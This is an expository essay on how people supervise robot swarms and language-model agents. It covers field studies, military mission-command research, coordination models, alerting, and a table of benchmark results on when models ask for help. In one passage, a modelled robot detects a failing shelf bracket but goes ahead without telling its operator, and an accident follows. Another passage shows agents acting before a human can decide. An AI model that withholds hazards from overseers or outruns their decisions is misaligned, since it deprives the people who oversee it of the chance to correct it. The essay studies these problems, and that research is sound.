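Field tests have used well over ten real robots. In November 2021, DARPA held the final exercise of its OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the two people who took turns commanding one team's swarm, and concluded that one person can supervise 100 robots of different types.

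The commander wore a virtual-reality headset in a room with no view of the robots. The task was to send drones and ground vehicles to search buildings, find a target and secure it. Coded tags around the town represented civilians, enemies and explosives, some of which could disable a robot. Shifts lasted from 1 to 3.5 hours. On the main days of the study, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones, which the commander controlled in the same way.

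The fan-out formula shows why nobody could have run this swarm one robot at a time. To manage a hundred robots that each needed 15 seconds of attention, one person would have to leave each robot working alone for nearly 25 minutes, but the drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes.

The commander instead gave orders to groups. On one day, a plan prepared before the mission sent out 91 vehicles with eight orders, about 11 vehicles per order. During the mission, the commander could pick a building to search, and the software would choose suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles planned their own routes and tried to free themselves when something blocked their way. Drones with low batteries could swap with fresh ones, and drones the "enemy" had put out of action flew back to the launch area by themselves. So vehicles the commander was not watching kept working, unlike the engines beyond the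 ceiling in the DEFACTO model. Other people changed the batteries, watched for safety problems and set up the software that passed on the orders.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and from the noise in the room. They counted 60 or more on a scale from 0 to 100 as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates from 12 shifts, 377 (about 3%) reached that level.

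That figure is rough. An eye tracker would not fit with the headset, so the researchers used a typical value for visual workload from an earlier model. One commander ranked visual workload as the largest part of the job. The noise meter kept failing, and they filled the gaps with random values based on its good readings. Stress also seems to have raised some estimates, because it increases heart rate and breathing as physical work does.

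On the day when invited visitors watched, 16% of the workload estimates from the first 35 minutes showed overload, compared with about 5% for the rest of the shift. The highest estimate came while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still stuck, and whether those flying back had finished their task or been hit. The longest overload lasted more than three and a half minutes, during another attempt to find out which vehicles were still active. Even with so much automation, finding out what had happened to the swarm was some of the hardest work. Workload also tended to rise when the commander chose particular vehicles for a task instead of leaving the choice to the software.

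Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years, so a new commander might struggle. The study did not compare one commander with two, or with none. It shows that a trained person can keep such a swarm going, but not how much that person helps. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that earlier research, which found that more robots meant more workload and often worse results, used ground robots. Most of the OFFSET vehicles were drones, which fly over the kerbs and other barriers that ground robots have to deal with.

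Splitting a large team between several commanders reduces the load on each, but they then have to coordinate with one another. Gao, Cummings and Solovey, in *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, studied ten groups of three people, each of whom controlled three simulated vehicles. When everyone had one vehicle of each type, two vehicles were sent to the same place about 17 times on average, compared with about 10 when each person specialised in one type. The specialists finished tasks faster overall, but teams with mixed vehicles did better when tasks arrived in bursts. In a second experiment, tools for sharing information reduced both the duplicated work and the workload.

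### Agents that keep working while people think

A person supervising language-model agents can also direct them as a group and leave the details to them, but the agents can then do a great deal before anyone has time to look. *RELIC* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents write software together and adopt rules for their own teamwork. In one run, the agents applied a single code-review rule 419 times, more than a human supervisor could sensibly check.

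Du and colleagues therefore built an interface around a "secretary", an agent that summarises the work, brings the person any decision that needs human judgement and shows the evidence on request. Four members of the research team, none of whom had helped design the system or its interfaces, compared this interface with one that also offered the secretary's help but kept most of the agents' activity in view. All four found the summary-based version easier to follow.

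But the agents kept working while the person read a summary or thought about a decision. Another agent with enough authority could settle the question before the person answered. A better summary shortens the reading, but the person still needs time to think. This was an informal trial by four insiders, so it shows that the problem occurs, but not how often or how serious it is.

Long and colleagues took more exact measurements when they tested ParallelPilot, their tool for monitoring several coding agents at once. Participants completed more programming tasks and worked faster with the tool. Most had little experience of running agents in parallel, and they predicted that the tool would let them comfortably supervise 1.44 more agents. This figure is their estimate, not a measured capacity. Their ratings of how much control they had and how well they could redirect an agent rose only slightly,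 by amounts that chance could explain.

Three agents was the usual number among the developers Long and colleagues interviewed. If that is close to the limit, the fan-out formula implies that each agent works alone for about twice as long as the developer spends dealing with it.

Relic's interface can also pause the agents while the person decides, so the situation stays as the person understood it and no agent can settle the question first. However, the whole team then waits for one human. Suppose each agent needs a two-minute decision after every 30 minutes of work, and everyone stops for each decision. Ten agents then lose 20 minutes for every 30 they work, so they achieve only as much as six agents that never stop. Twenty achieve less than nine that never stop, and no number of agents can achieve as much as 15. This limit is 30 ÷ 2, the neglect time divided by the interaction time, which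 is almost exactly the limit that fan-out describes.

Pausing only the agent that needs the decision loses much less working time. Ten agents would then achieve about as much as nine that never stop, as long as they rarely needed decisions at the same time. But the other agents might change something the decision depends on. Du and colleagues suggest other compromises, such as waiting only before actions that nobody can undo, or slowing down part of the work.

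All of these options work only if the task can wait. Code stays as it is while the agents are paused, but a fire keeps spreading when the engines stop, and a hovering drone keeps draining its battery.

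## What should the commander tell the agents?

The commander of the Fort Campbell swarm could send out about eleven vehicles with one order because the vehicles planned their own routes. Agents that can work out less for themselves need more detailed instructions, and the commander can only give details that the global view contains. The commander of the six fire engines could send Engine 4 three kinds of message.

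| Message | Example | What the commander must know | What the agent must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed order | "Connect to the hydrant on Mill Street and aim two hoses at the north wall." | Conditions on the street when the order arrives | Carry out the steps |
| Goal with constraints | "Keep the fire from crossing the alley. Do not call a second engine." | Which results are possible, and which methods would do harm elsewhere | Choose a method that suits the street |
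| Statement of intent | "The hospital cannot evacuate before evening, so keep the fire away from it until then. We can lose the warehouses." | The purpose and the priorities | Notice when the plan no longer serves the purpose, and find one that does |

An agent can follow the detailed order without knowing that there is a hospital. But the commander has to know that the Mill Street hydrant works, which the map does not show. Adding conditions ("if the hydrant is dry, use the one on Dock Street") soon becomes impractical, because each relevant yes-or-no fact doubles the number of cases, and ten facts give 1,024.

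When the commander gives an agent a goal, the agent chooses which hydrant to use. The commander still has to foresee which methods would hurt the rest of the team, as with the second engine in the pump example. If the fire approaches the hospital along another street, an agent that knows only its goal will keep defending the alley.

An agent that knows the commander's intent can move to the other street if it also knows about the fire there. Intent gives the agent a purpose but doesn't replace missing facts, so the commander often has to send both.

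### Mission command

Armies have debated since the early nineteenth century how much commanders should spell out. The U.S. Army's *ADRP 6-0* (2012) contrasts *detailed command* with *mission command*, in which the commander tells subordinates what to achieve, why, and within what limits, but lets them choose the method. It traces mission command to the German idea of *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission-type tactics", under which officers had a duty to do whatever they judged the situation required. The U.S. Army has preferred this style since the 1980s. In a 2019 revision, which the Army announced in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, mission command decentralises execution "appropriate to the situation", which leaves room for tighter control.

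The case for mission command rests largely on the difference between what commanders and subordinates know. According to the doctrine text that The Lightning Press reproduces in *ADRP 6-0 Mission Command (2012)*, nobody is ever informed enough to make every important decision in a battle, or able to keep up with the number of decisions, and subordinates often understand events better. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, find the same structure in air traffic control and nuclear power plants. A remote supervisor gives plans to several people on the spot, who adapt them to unexpected local conditions according to what they think the supervisor intended.

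A commander who cannot see local detail can still state intent, because it depends on things the commander does know. Intent also tends to stay true for longer, so agents can still use it when contact fails. A red square on the map may be out of date within minutes, but the hospital will need protection until evening whatever happens to the hydrants.

Officers do not always find it easy to write down their intent. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 military intent statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words. In *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, Shattuck (2000), an Army officer who taught at West Point, quotes a long statement by a brigade commander who took pride in such statements. Most of it told each unit what to do. When a battalion commander later asked what his job was, the brigade commander replied with some irritation that if the battalion commander got this one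 thing wrong, another force would not be able to get through. Shattuck thought this reply was arguably the clearer statement of intent.

### Do subordinates understand the intent?

Shattuck tested how well commanders communicate their intent in four active-duty US Army battalions, each with four company commanders. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack. The battalion commanders and their staffs had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write theirs and brief them back.

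An investigator read all the orders and wrote two reports of unexpected situations for each battalion. In the first, the companies could not complete their assigned mission but could still achieve the battalion commander's larger purpose. In the second, they had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The intent statements contained enough information to deal with both situations. Each battalion commander described the response he expected, each company commander described what he would do, and the battalion commander then judged whether the two matched.

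The battalion commanders found a match in 17 of the 32 episodes, or 53%. In three of these, the company commander had misinterpreted the information and reached the expected answer by coincidence. In another three, the responses differed substantially, but the battalion commander accepted them because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding those six leaves 11 of 32, or 34%.

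Company commanders who matched the intent began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those who failed generally did not refer to the statement. One wanted to move his company when there was no time, and the enemy would have hit it from the side on the way. Some would not act without more information, and others overlooked information they already had. Some kept to their assigned mission although a major event nearby had put the larger purpose at risk. In some cases, the two officers understood a standard military term, such as "delay", differently.

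Shattuck found no link between the company commanders' success and how long they had served under their battalion commanders, which ranged from one week to 21 months. But sixteen people are too few to rule out a link.

The study measured agreement with the battalion commander, so it counted any response he did not expect as a failure, even if it would have worked. It also had no comparison group that received only detailed orders. Such a group would have had serious trouble with the first report, because the assigned mission was no longer possible. The poor result is still striking, since the battalion commanders knew the study was about intent and had good reason to state theirs carefully.

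Some of these mistakes have close equivalents in machines. A program with a fixed goal will keep pursuing it when the purpose requires something else, as some of the officers did. Misunderstood words could be a bigger problem for machines. The officers disagreed about terms even though they belonged to the same army, and a commander and an agent may have no common training. Forgetting the statement looks easier to prevent, because a designer can put the intent in front of a language model at every decision, though the model may still fail to apply it.

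Agents also make it easier to check for misunderstandings in advance. Shattuck proposed turning the experiment into a training exercise, in which a commander and subordinates respond separately to three to five surprising reports and then compare their reasoning on video. A software agent could respond to hundreds of such reports before a mission, but the commander could respond to only a few, so someone would have to choose the ones most likely to reveal a disagreement.

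### Commands that change the goal

A machine can act on a broad command only if something connects the command to the machine's choice of actions. *Multi-Agent Planning with High-Level Human Guidance* (Wu, Zilberstein and Jennings, 2020) makes that connection through the reward. It starts from the Dec-POMDP, a model in which agents with different observations share one reward, and adds a list of commands that a human operator can give. The reward for taking the joint action a in state s then also depends on the current command c, so R(s, a) becomes R(s, c, a). Commands change only this reward, not how the world works.

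In one task, two robots on a small grid push boxes. The operator can tell them to push any box, only the small box on the left, only the small box on the right, or only the large box, which takes both robots to move. When the command is "only the left box", the robots gain 100 points for pushing that box and lose 100 for pushing another. Choosing among the four commands takes two bits, and the robots work out the turns and moves themselves.

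Before the mission, the software computes a policy for each robot that gives an action for every combination of its own past observations and the operator's command. The robots can therefore switch goals during a run without coordinating again. To plan well, the software also has to predict the operator's next command. The simpler version assumes that the present command will stay in force, and a second version learns from records of earlier operators. Finding the best policies is at least as hard as in an ordinary Dec-POMDP, so Wu and colleagues use an approximate method.

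Thirty people took part in the tests. In the box task, an animal was sometimes trapped behind a box, where only the operator could see it. Robots without guidance injured the animal in 87.1% of tests. The injury rate fell below 1% when an operator could give a command at every step. It was between 4% and 5% with a command every three steps, and with a command every seven steps it rose to about 35% for the learned version and 43% for the simpler one. Only the first five participants used the simpler version, so the difference between them is uncertain.

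By design, the operator had a vital fact that the robots lacked, so good guidance was guaranteed to help. The result still shows that a two-bit command can be enough to pass on the benefit of such a fact. A statement of intent would not have been enough, because a robot told to protect animals still cannot see one behind a box. With long intervals, the robots kept following a command after the situation had changed, which shows the weakness of a goal that depends on changing facts.

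### From speech to a formal task

A list of four commands is too short for a large mission. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *HECTOR*, describe a system that accepts a new mission by voice, text or template and converts it into *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order. One mission in their simulations has this form:

◇(deliver ∧ ◇survey) ∧ (¬capture U survey)

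Here ◇ means "at some point", ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The robots must make a delivery and later survey the area, and must not try to capture moving targets until they have surveyed it. The formula fixes the order of the tasks but not which robots do them or which routes they take.

The software splits the mission into tasks and forms teams with enough robots of the right types. Each team's leader divides its task among the members, who report back to the leader, so the operator does not have to follow every robot. Forming teams also speeds up planning. In a test with 80 robots and 30 tasks, HECTOR averaged 0.46 seconds per plan, while a method that assigned each robot individually took about 90 seconds.

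The operator can also cancel a mission, change its deadline or priority, or assign particular robots to it. Assigning robots is close to giving a detailed order, so the operator can choose how much to specify within the same interface. Tasks already under way generally continue when the software replans.

Formal requests make some contradictions easy to detect. In a simulated mission with 80 robots, the operator raised the priority of one task and then assigned ten robots to another, which left too few robots of the right type for the first. The software displayed the conflict, and the operator chose to keep the priority request. An officer with a long written intent statement might not have noticed such a conflict until the robots ran short.

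Translating speech into logic adds a source of error, and the robots will carry out a misunderstood request as efficiently as a correct one. The operator can check the tasks and formulas on the screen, but this takes time and skill. Wang, Luo and colleagues compared planning methods and did not run a controlled study of operators, so it is unknown how often people would catch a bad translation. The formula also omits the reason for the mission. If the delivery becomes pointless, the robots cannot detect this, and the operator has to cancel it.

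### A coach that sees everything

*Coach-Player Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Team Composition* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the clearest formal model of an adviser with a global view, COPA (short for "coach and player"). The coach sees the whole situation, including each player's skill, while the players see only what is near them. Both are neural networks that learn together by trial and error from the team's shared reward.

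The game proceeds as follows:

1. Every few steps, the coach examines the complete state of the game.
2. It calculates a *strategy vector*, a short list of numbers, for each player.
3. It compares each new vector with the one that player already has, and sends the new one only if the distance between them is at least a threshold, β.
4. Until the next update, each player chooses its actions from its own observations and its latest vector.

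Suppose each vector has two numbers and β is 1. If a player has (1.0, 0.5) and the coach calculates (1.3, 0.9), the distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so the coach sends nothing. If the coach calculates (2.0, 2.0), the distance is about 1.8, so the coach sends the update.

The players could learn to ignore the vectors, so Liu and colleagues add a second training objective. It favours vectors that an observer could identify from what the player sees and does afterwards, which forces different advice to lead to different behaviour. Adding this objective sped up learning and improved the final results.

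They also prove a limit on how much the team can lose by skipping updates. The gap between its value and the best possible value is at most

2(nηβ + κ) ÷ (1 − γ)

where n is the number of players, η is how strongly the expected result depends on the vectors, κ is the error in what the networks have learned, and γ is the weight given to later rewards. The part of the limit due to skipped updates grows in proportion to β. If γ is 0.99, a common choice, the formula multiplies everything in the brackets by 200, so it promises little in practice and the experiments matter more.

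In the main experiment, players collected resources, brought them home and caught an occasional invader. They differed in speed and in how well they collected each type of resource. The networks trained in teams of two to four and then played in larger teams without further training. The table below shows the results with five players. The middle column is how often global information reached the players, where 100% means every player at every step.

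| Team | Global information | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Partial views, no coach | 0% | 96.9 |
| Full views, no coach | 100% | 157.4 |
| Coach updates everyone every four steps | 25% | 175.6 |
| Coach skips small changes (β = 3) | 13% | 168.8 |
| Coach skips larger changes (β = 5) | 8% | 149.3 |
| Coach skips still larger changes (β = 8) | 4% | 109.4 |

Cutting communication from 25% to 13% reduced the team's reward by only about 4%, and the team still beat players who could see everything. Cutting it to 4% reduced the reward by 38%, to below the 115.3 scored by a simple hand-written rule. The reward also fell faster in versions of the game where more things changed, so 13% is not a target for other tasks.

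Liu and colleagues tested a coach that gave advice at intervals from 2 to 24 steps. It did best at four, so more frequent advice was not always better. They suggest that a coach helps most when it keeps the players' behaviour consistent over time. A commander who revises a plan every few seconds could make the agents' behaviour less consistent.

### When a full view makes players worse

The second experiment was a rescue game on a ten-by-ten grid of buildings, with up to ten fires at once and robots of varying skill. Players who saw the whole grid did worse than those who saw only their surroundings. Players with partial views and a coach did better than both groups, even with communication at 15%. When the researchers gradually widened the coached players' view, the players did worse in new games.

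Extra messages also hurt some of the TeamGym teams. Here, Liu and colleagues suspect that the full view made the game harder to learn. The result suggests that a designer should test whether agents can use the whole map before sending it to them. It does not justify hiding the map from agents in general, because a full view raised the reward in the resource game from 96.9 to 157.4.

The coach had less success in the battle game *StarCraft*. In one set of battles, the team won 26% of the time when the coach updated everyone every four steps and 14% when communication fell to 4%. A team without a coach won 13% of the time. The researchers describe performance at the lower communication level as still strong, but the coach's advantage had shrunk from 13 percentage points to one.

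COPA's coach sees the complete, current state at each update, while a human commander's picture is old and partly summarised. The vectors it sends have no meaning outside the networks that learned them, so a person could not write one. The coach also calculates a new strategy for every player before deciding whether to send it, so the threshold reduces how many messages it sends but not how much it computes. A human commander's capacity to think may be more limited than their capacity to send messages.

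### Language models in the coach's role

A language model can give advice in words that people can read. In *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems*, Siedler and Gemp (2025) used one in place of a human controller for three simulated aircraft that were learning to fight a wildfire. The controller received information about all three, including their positions and any fires they had detected, and had to devise a broad strategy for putting out every fire. A second use of the model, the *mediator*, turned the strategy into specific locations for each aircraft to fly to. These instructions overrode the aircraft's own choices for up to 300 steps.

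The researchers compared the free-form strategy with a simple rule, in which the controller always told agents to go to the closest fire, and with no controller at all. They ran each arrangement ten times with two small language models. The average reward was 238 without guidance, 331 or 372 with the free-form strategy, depending on the model, and 376 or 438 with the simple rule. The simple rule also earned more than twice as many points as the free-form strategy for putting out burning trees. These figures favor the simple rule, although the paper's abstract describes the free-form controller as having the stronger effect.

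The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models, so a current model might well devise better strategies. The comparison still shows why a test of guidance needs a simple rule as a baseline. Agents without guidance are easy to beat when they have barely learned the task.

*Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (September 2026) compared guidance at different levels of detail. Its agents were language models that had to solve puzzles together, such as choosing one of three colours each so that no two neighbours matched. Some received a description of the functions in a suitable algorithm, some received those functions in *pseudocode* (a step-by-step outline in near-English), and some received the whole algorithm in pseudocode. In most cases, the agents did best with guidance about the functions, which left some decisions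 to them.

For comparison, other agents ran the algorithm as finished code. They followed it without mistakes, but on puzzles that required the whole network to coordinate, they still fell short of the best answer because the algorithm did not guarantee one. A detailed order has the same weakness, since agents who follow it perfectly will reproduce any flaw in the plan. However, these agents received general instructions for a type of puzzle and had no coach watching the particular situation.

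### How much to spell out

Subordinates who understand the aim can still fail to coordinate if their commander leaves too much to them. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his units a destination, a route and 48 hours, and told them not to signal for more men, arms or vehicles. At one point, a brigade stood and watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later blamed the lack of a strong controlling hand to coordinate the brigades.

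A commander does not have to choose between an order and its purpose, and can send both. The purpose helps when local facts have changed and the order no longer works. It can also do harm, because an agent that feels free to adapt may abandon an order that was still good. Let q be the chance that the facts have changed, r the chance that the agent then finds the right response, and e the chance that it departs from a good order without need. If a wrong action achieves nothing, adding the purpose is worthwhile when

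q × r > (1 − q) × e

Suppose agents interpret intent about as well as Shattuck's officers did on the strictest count, so that r is about one third, and they abandon one good order in ten, so that e is 0.1. The commander should add the purpose only if the facts change more than about 23% of the time. If the agents found the right response nine times in ten, the threshold would drop to 10%. These numbers are illustrative, and agreement with a commander is only a rough measure of success. Rehearsing surprises before a mission would give a commander some idea of r and e.

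## When should an agent interrupt the commander?

When the pressure at Engine 4's hydrant halves, the value of reporting it depends on the commander's plan. If the commander is relying on Engine 4 to keep the fire from the hospital, this is the most important news in the city. If the commander is about to send Engine 4 elsewhere, the news is useless, and reading it takes attention away from the other five engines. The agent can't tell which case it is in, because everything it can observe from its own street is the same in both.

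Like any message, an interruption is worthwhile only if it improves the commander's decision enough to outweigh its drawbacks. To judge that, the agent would need information that perhaps only the commander has, such as the current plan, the latest news from other streets and how busy the commander is. The agent could ask, but that would also interrupt the commander.

### Which alerts are worth sending

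Wilkins and colleagues gave their monitoring assistants a copy of the team's plan, with each unit's tasks, routes and deadlines. An assistant could compare incoming reports with the plan and warn its user when a unit was late, off its route or in danger.

The *value of information* is how much a fact would help the user decide, while the *value of an alert* is how much it would help to draw the user's attention to that fact now. An important fact may not justify an alert while the user is dealing with something more urgent. An alert can be useful even when the user has already seen the fact, for example just before a decision that depends on it, if the user seems to have forgotten it.

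The assistants could not measure what their users were aware of, so they estimated it from the alerts they had already sent. After an alert about an enemy threat, an assistant held back similar alerts about it for 90 seconds. Later repeats depended on whether the threat had grown much stronger or come much closer. After 12 minutes, the assistant assumed the user might have forgotten the original alert. It ignored delays of less than 30 seconds unless the plan set a tighter limit. It also merged related problems in several small units into one alert about their parent unit.

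The final 90 minutes of a simulated battle produced more than 45,000 events. Filters passed 13,000 of them on for analysis, and the battalion commander's assistant issued 73 alerts, or one every 74 seconds on average. The developers and their military experts judged fewer than 10% of the alerts not worth sending, and none of these were among the most urgent.

However, no commander fought the battle while receiving these alerts. If each took 15 seconds to deal with, they would take a fifth of the commander's time. Wilkins and colleagues say they have no firm data on how many unwanted alerts would make people perform worse or switch the assistant off.

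They cite a study of a children's intensive care unit in which 86% of alarms were false. Suppose a commander loses 1 point by looking into an alert and gains 6 by discovering a real fault, as in the pump example. If only 14% of alerts are real, looking into one gains an average of 0.84 points, less than the 1 point lost. The commander would do better to ignore them all, including the real ones. If 90% were real, looking would gain an average of 5.4 points. A needless alert therefore wastes the time it takes to read and also makes later alerts from the same source less worth reading.

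### The robot that does not ask

An agent may also stay silent because it predicts that the commander will not act on a warning. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this silence can cause an accident even when both sides want the same result.

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item from a top shelf at high speed. Its sensors can detect whether the shelf's bracket is about to give way. The human operator cannot see the bracket but knows how much each outcome matters.

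| Outcome | Value | Chance if the bracket is sound | Chance if it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stack falls and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 0 | 0.70 |
| The item drops and causes a small spill | −700 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Normal pick | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Pick 30% faster, no problems | +500 | 0.80 | 0 |

The job's expected payoff is 430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is failing. The robot can act at once or ask the operator first. If it asks, the operator can trust it and let it go ahead, or oversee it, which here means cancelling the job for a payoff of 0. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, and overseeing doesn't lower it further. If the robot doesn't ask, the operator can't intervene.

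The operator thinks there is a 0.30 chance that the bracket is failing, so the job's expected payoff is

0.70 × 430 + 0.30 × (−840) = +49

An operator who infers nothing from the robot's question would therefore still trust the robot after it asked. The robot has detected the failing bracket, but it predicts that asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing the operator's decision, so it goes ahead without asking. Its expected payoff is −840.

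Now suppose both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator can then infer from the question that the bracket is failing. The operator's estimate of the payoff falls from +49 to −840, and the operator cancels the job. The team loses only the 100 deducted for asking.

To work out the average gain, Tong also allows for the robot's uncertainty about what the operator values. There is a 0.5 chance that the operator would want to cancel a hazardous job. Otherwise, the operator would have no reason to cancel it even knowing about the bracket. Compared with a robot that never asks, the team gains an average of

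0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96

per job. If the robot were certain that the operator wanted to avoid the accident, the gain would be 0.30 × (840 − 100) = 222.

A robot that has found a hazard should ask the operator when the chance that the operator would want to cancel is above 100 ÷ 840, or about 12%. The operator's 30% estimate does not affect this threshold, because asking replaces that estimate with the robot's knowledge. But an operator who does not treat the question as evidence of a hazard will cancel only if their own estimate of the hazard is above 430 ÷ 1,270, or about 34%. The estimate in the example is just below that level, so a slightly more suspicious operator would have prevented the accident.

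Tong applies the same reasoning to a chief executive who supervises a coding agent. The agent finds a hidden fault that a planned change would expose, but the executive cannot read the code and expects the change to go well.

### How a question becomes credible

The robot's question is informative only because the robot stays silent when the bracket is sound. If it asked before every job, the operator's estimate would stay at 0.30, so the operator would trust the robot each time and the team would lose 100 per job with no benefit. Report by exception depends on a similar agreement about what silence means.

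With Tong's figures, asking benefits the team as long as at least about half of the robot's questions concern real hazards. A question about a real hazard gains an average of 320 (0.5 × 840 − 100). A question about a sound bracket loses an average of 315 (0.5 × 430 + 100), because the operator cancels a good job half the time.

If the robot repeatedly acts without asking, the operator can learn from the results, because in this version of the model the robot's proposals are either hazardous in every round or safe in every round. In the warehouse, 90% of hazardous jobs end in an accident that could not happen with a sound bracket, so the operator usually learns of the hazard after one job, but only through an accident.

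Learning takes longer when the results are less clear. The expected number of jobs before the operator starts overseeing is at least L ÷ η, where L is how far the operator's belief has to move, measured in log-odds, and η is the average evidence from one job. Moving from 30% to the 34% threshold requires an L of about 0.18. If each job gave 0.02 units of evidence, the operator would need at least about nine jobs on average.

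The robot can speed this up by asking even when it expects the operator to trust it this time. Tong assumes that the question affects the operator's decisions only from the next job onward, so the first hazardous job goes ahead, but an operator who wants to avoid accidents cancels the later ones. Asking is better than never asking if the probability of having such an operator is above 12% divided by γ, the weight given to the next job's payoff relative to this one's. If γ is 0.9, the threshold is about 13%.

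This solution assumes the operator already knows that the robot asks only about hazards. A real operator might have to learn this, perhaps by inspecting the shelves after the first few questions. If those inspections found nothing wrong, the operator would have little reason to take the next question as a sign of a hazard. Tong suggests designing the interface so that questions are rare enough to be informative.

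In the model, the robot cannot tell the operator that the bracket is failing, which would be the most obvious remedy. The robot's question has no content, and the operator can only accept or cancel the job, not inspect the shelf. The model also assumes that the robot's sensors are never wrong and that a fallen stack does not obstruct the next job. With several robots, the operator would have to divide attention among their questions, so the penalty for asking would not stay at 100. Tong leaves the best policy for repeated jobs as an open problem, and nobody has tested the model's predictions on people.

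### Offering information before anyone asks

In a larger team, an agent also has to work out which teammate needs a fact and when. Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, studied this with a simulated drone that photographed targets. A navigator planned the route, a pilot flew the drone and a photographer operated the camera, all communicating by text. For each target, the navigator had to give the pilot the details, the pilot and photographer had to agree on height and speed, and the photographer had to report whether the picture was good.

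Thirty teams, with 70 participants in total, each flew five 40-minute missions. In ten teams the pilot was a *synthetic teammate*, a program built on a model of human thinking. Another ten had an inexperienced human pilot. In the last ten, an experimenter acted as an expert pilot and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments.

| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Inexperienced human pilot | Expert human pilot |
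|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates within the team | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The teams with a synthetic pilot scored about as well overall as those with an inexperienced human, and the difference between 293 and 249 could be due to chance. But the teams with a synthetic pilot handled each target less efficiently, and their members gave fewer updates and had to repeat more requests. Teams with an expert pilot did best. Their odds of overcoming an unexpected event, such as a new target, were about four times those of teams with an inexperienced pilot and seven times those of teams with a synthetic one. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the comparison, concluded that agents could become full teammates but needed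 to get better at working with others.

The synthetic pilot could ask for what it needed but did not anticipate what its teammates needed. In *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019) argue that its passivity spread to its human teammates. If they are right, an agent that volunteers little information can also reduce what a commander hears from the humans on the team.

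People may also behave differently because they think a teammate is a machine. In an earlier experiment with 20 teams, every pilot was human, but the researchers told half the teams that the pilot was synthetic. Those teams planned less and handled targets less efficiently. Some of the synthetic pilot's apparent weakness may therefore come from its teammates' expectations.

The experiment cannot show how much of the expert's advantage came from sharing information at the right time, because the expert also flew better. The synthetic pilot understood only limited English, so participants had to phrase their messages carefully. It also stopped responding in four missions, and the researchers had to estimate the missing scores. Today's language models would understand the messages much better but would still have to work out what the photographer needed to know.

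In a third experiment, a person imitated the synthetic pilot for 20 teams over ten missions. Team members offered more information and requested less as their scores improved, although practice could explain both changes. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that draws on research into remotely piloted aircraft, also attributes weaker coordination in mixed teams to agents' failure to anticipate.

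### A partner that asks on nearly every turn

*Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication* (Chen, Fried and Topcu, 2024) tested an agent with the opposite tendency. Two players took turns moving one piece through a maze to a treasure. Each saw a different set of walls, and only one could see the treasure. The 150 participants played five rounds with another person, an agent that could exchange messages, or a similar agent that could not.

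On most turns, the communicating agent asked its partner to make a specific move. If the partner refused because of a wall, the agent recorded the wall and planned around it. Its requests therefore also helped it learn what the partner could see, and it built up a fairly good picture of the hidden walls, with some mistakes.

Pairs with a communicating agent needed fewer turns than pairs with a silent agent in four of the five rounds, and took about the same time or less. The communicating agent sent an average of 17.6 messages per round, and its partner sent 9.2. When two people played together, each sent about 7.3. The agent's messages were about twice as long as its partner's.

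In the fifth round, one player saw a wall that cut off the treasure completely, so the pair had to plan a longer route together. Human pairs did much better than either kind of human-agent pair, and pairs with the communicating agent did slightly worse than pairs with the silent one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the time spent on messages may explain the difference. They also point out that the agent could suggest only one step at a time, not a whole route. Its program did not calculate whether a message was worth sending.

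### Do language models ask at the right moments?

Language-model agents can decide for themselves when to ask. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes the choice as a comparison between the cost of a mistake and the cost of a person's time. If the person would always give the right answer, the agent should ask when

chance of being wrong > cost of asking ÷ cost of a mistake

If the penalty is 5 for asking a question and 50 for making a mistake, the agent should ask whenever it has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. An agent that is wrong 20% of the time but estimates its error rate at 5% would never ask. In the study's tests, some models overestimated their accuracy and others underestimated it, and the direction of the error also varied by subject. A rule that works well with one model may therefore fail with another.

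*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki et al., 2026) tests whether agents notice that they need help. It uses 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five deliberate gaps where a necessary detail is missing, ambiguous or contradicted. Agents can question a simulated human, which supplies a detail only when asked about it. The table shows the results for the database tasks, where passing means succeeding in at least one of three attempts.

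| Model | Passed with all the details | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |

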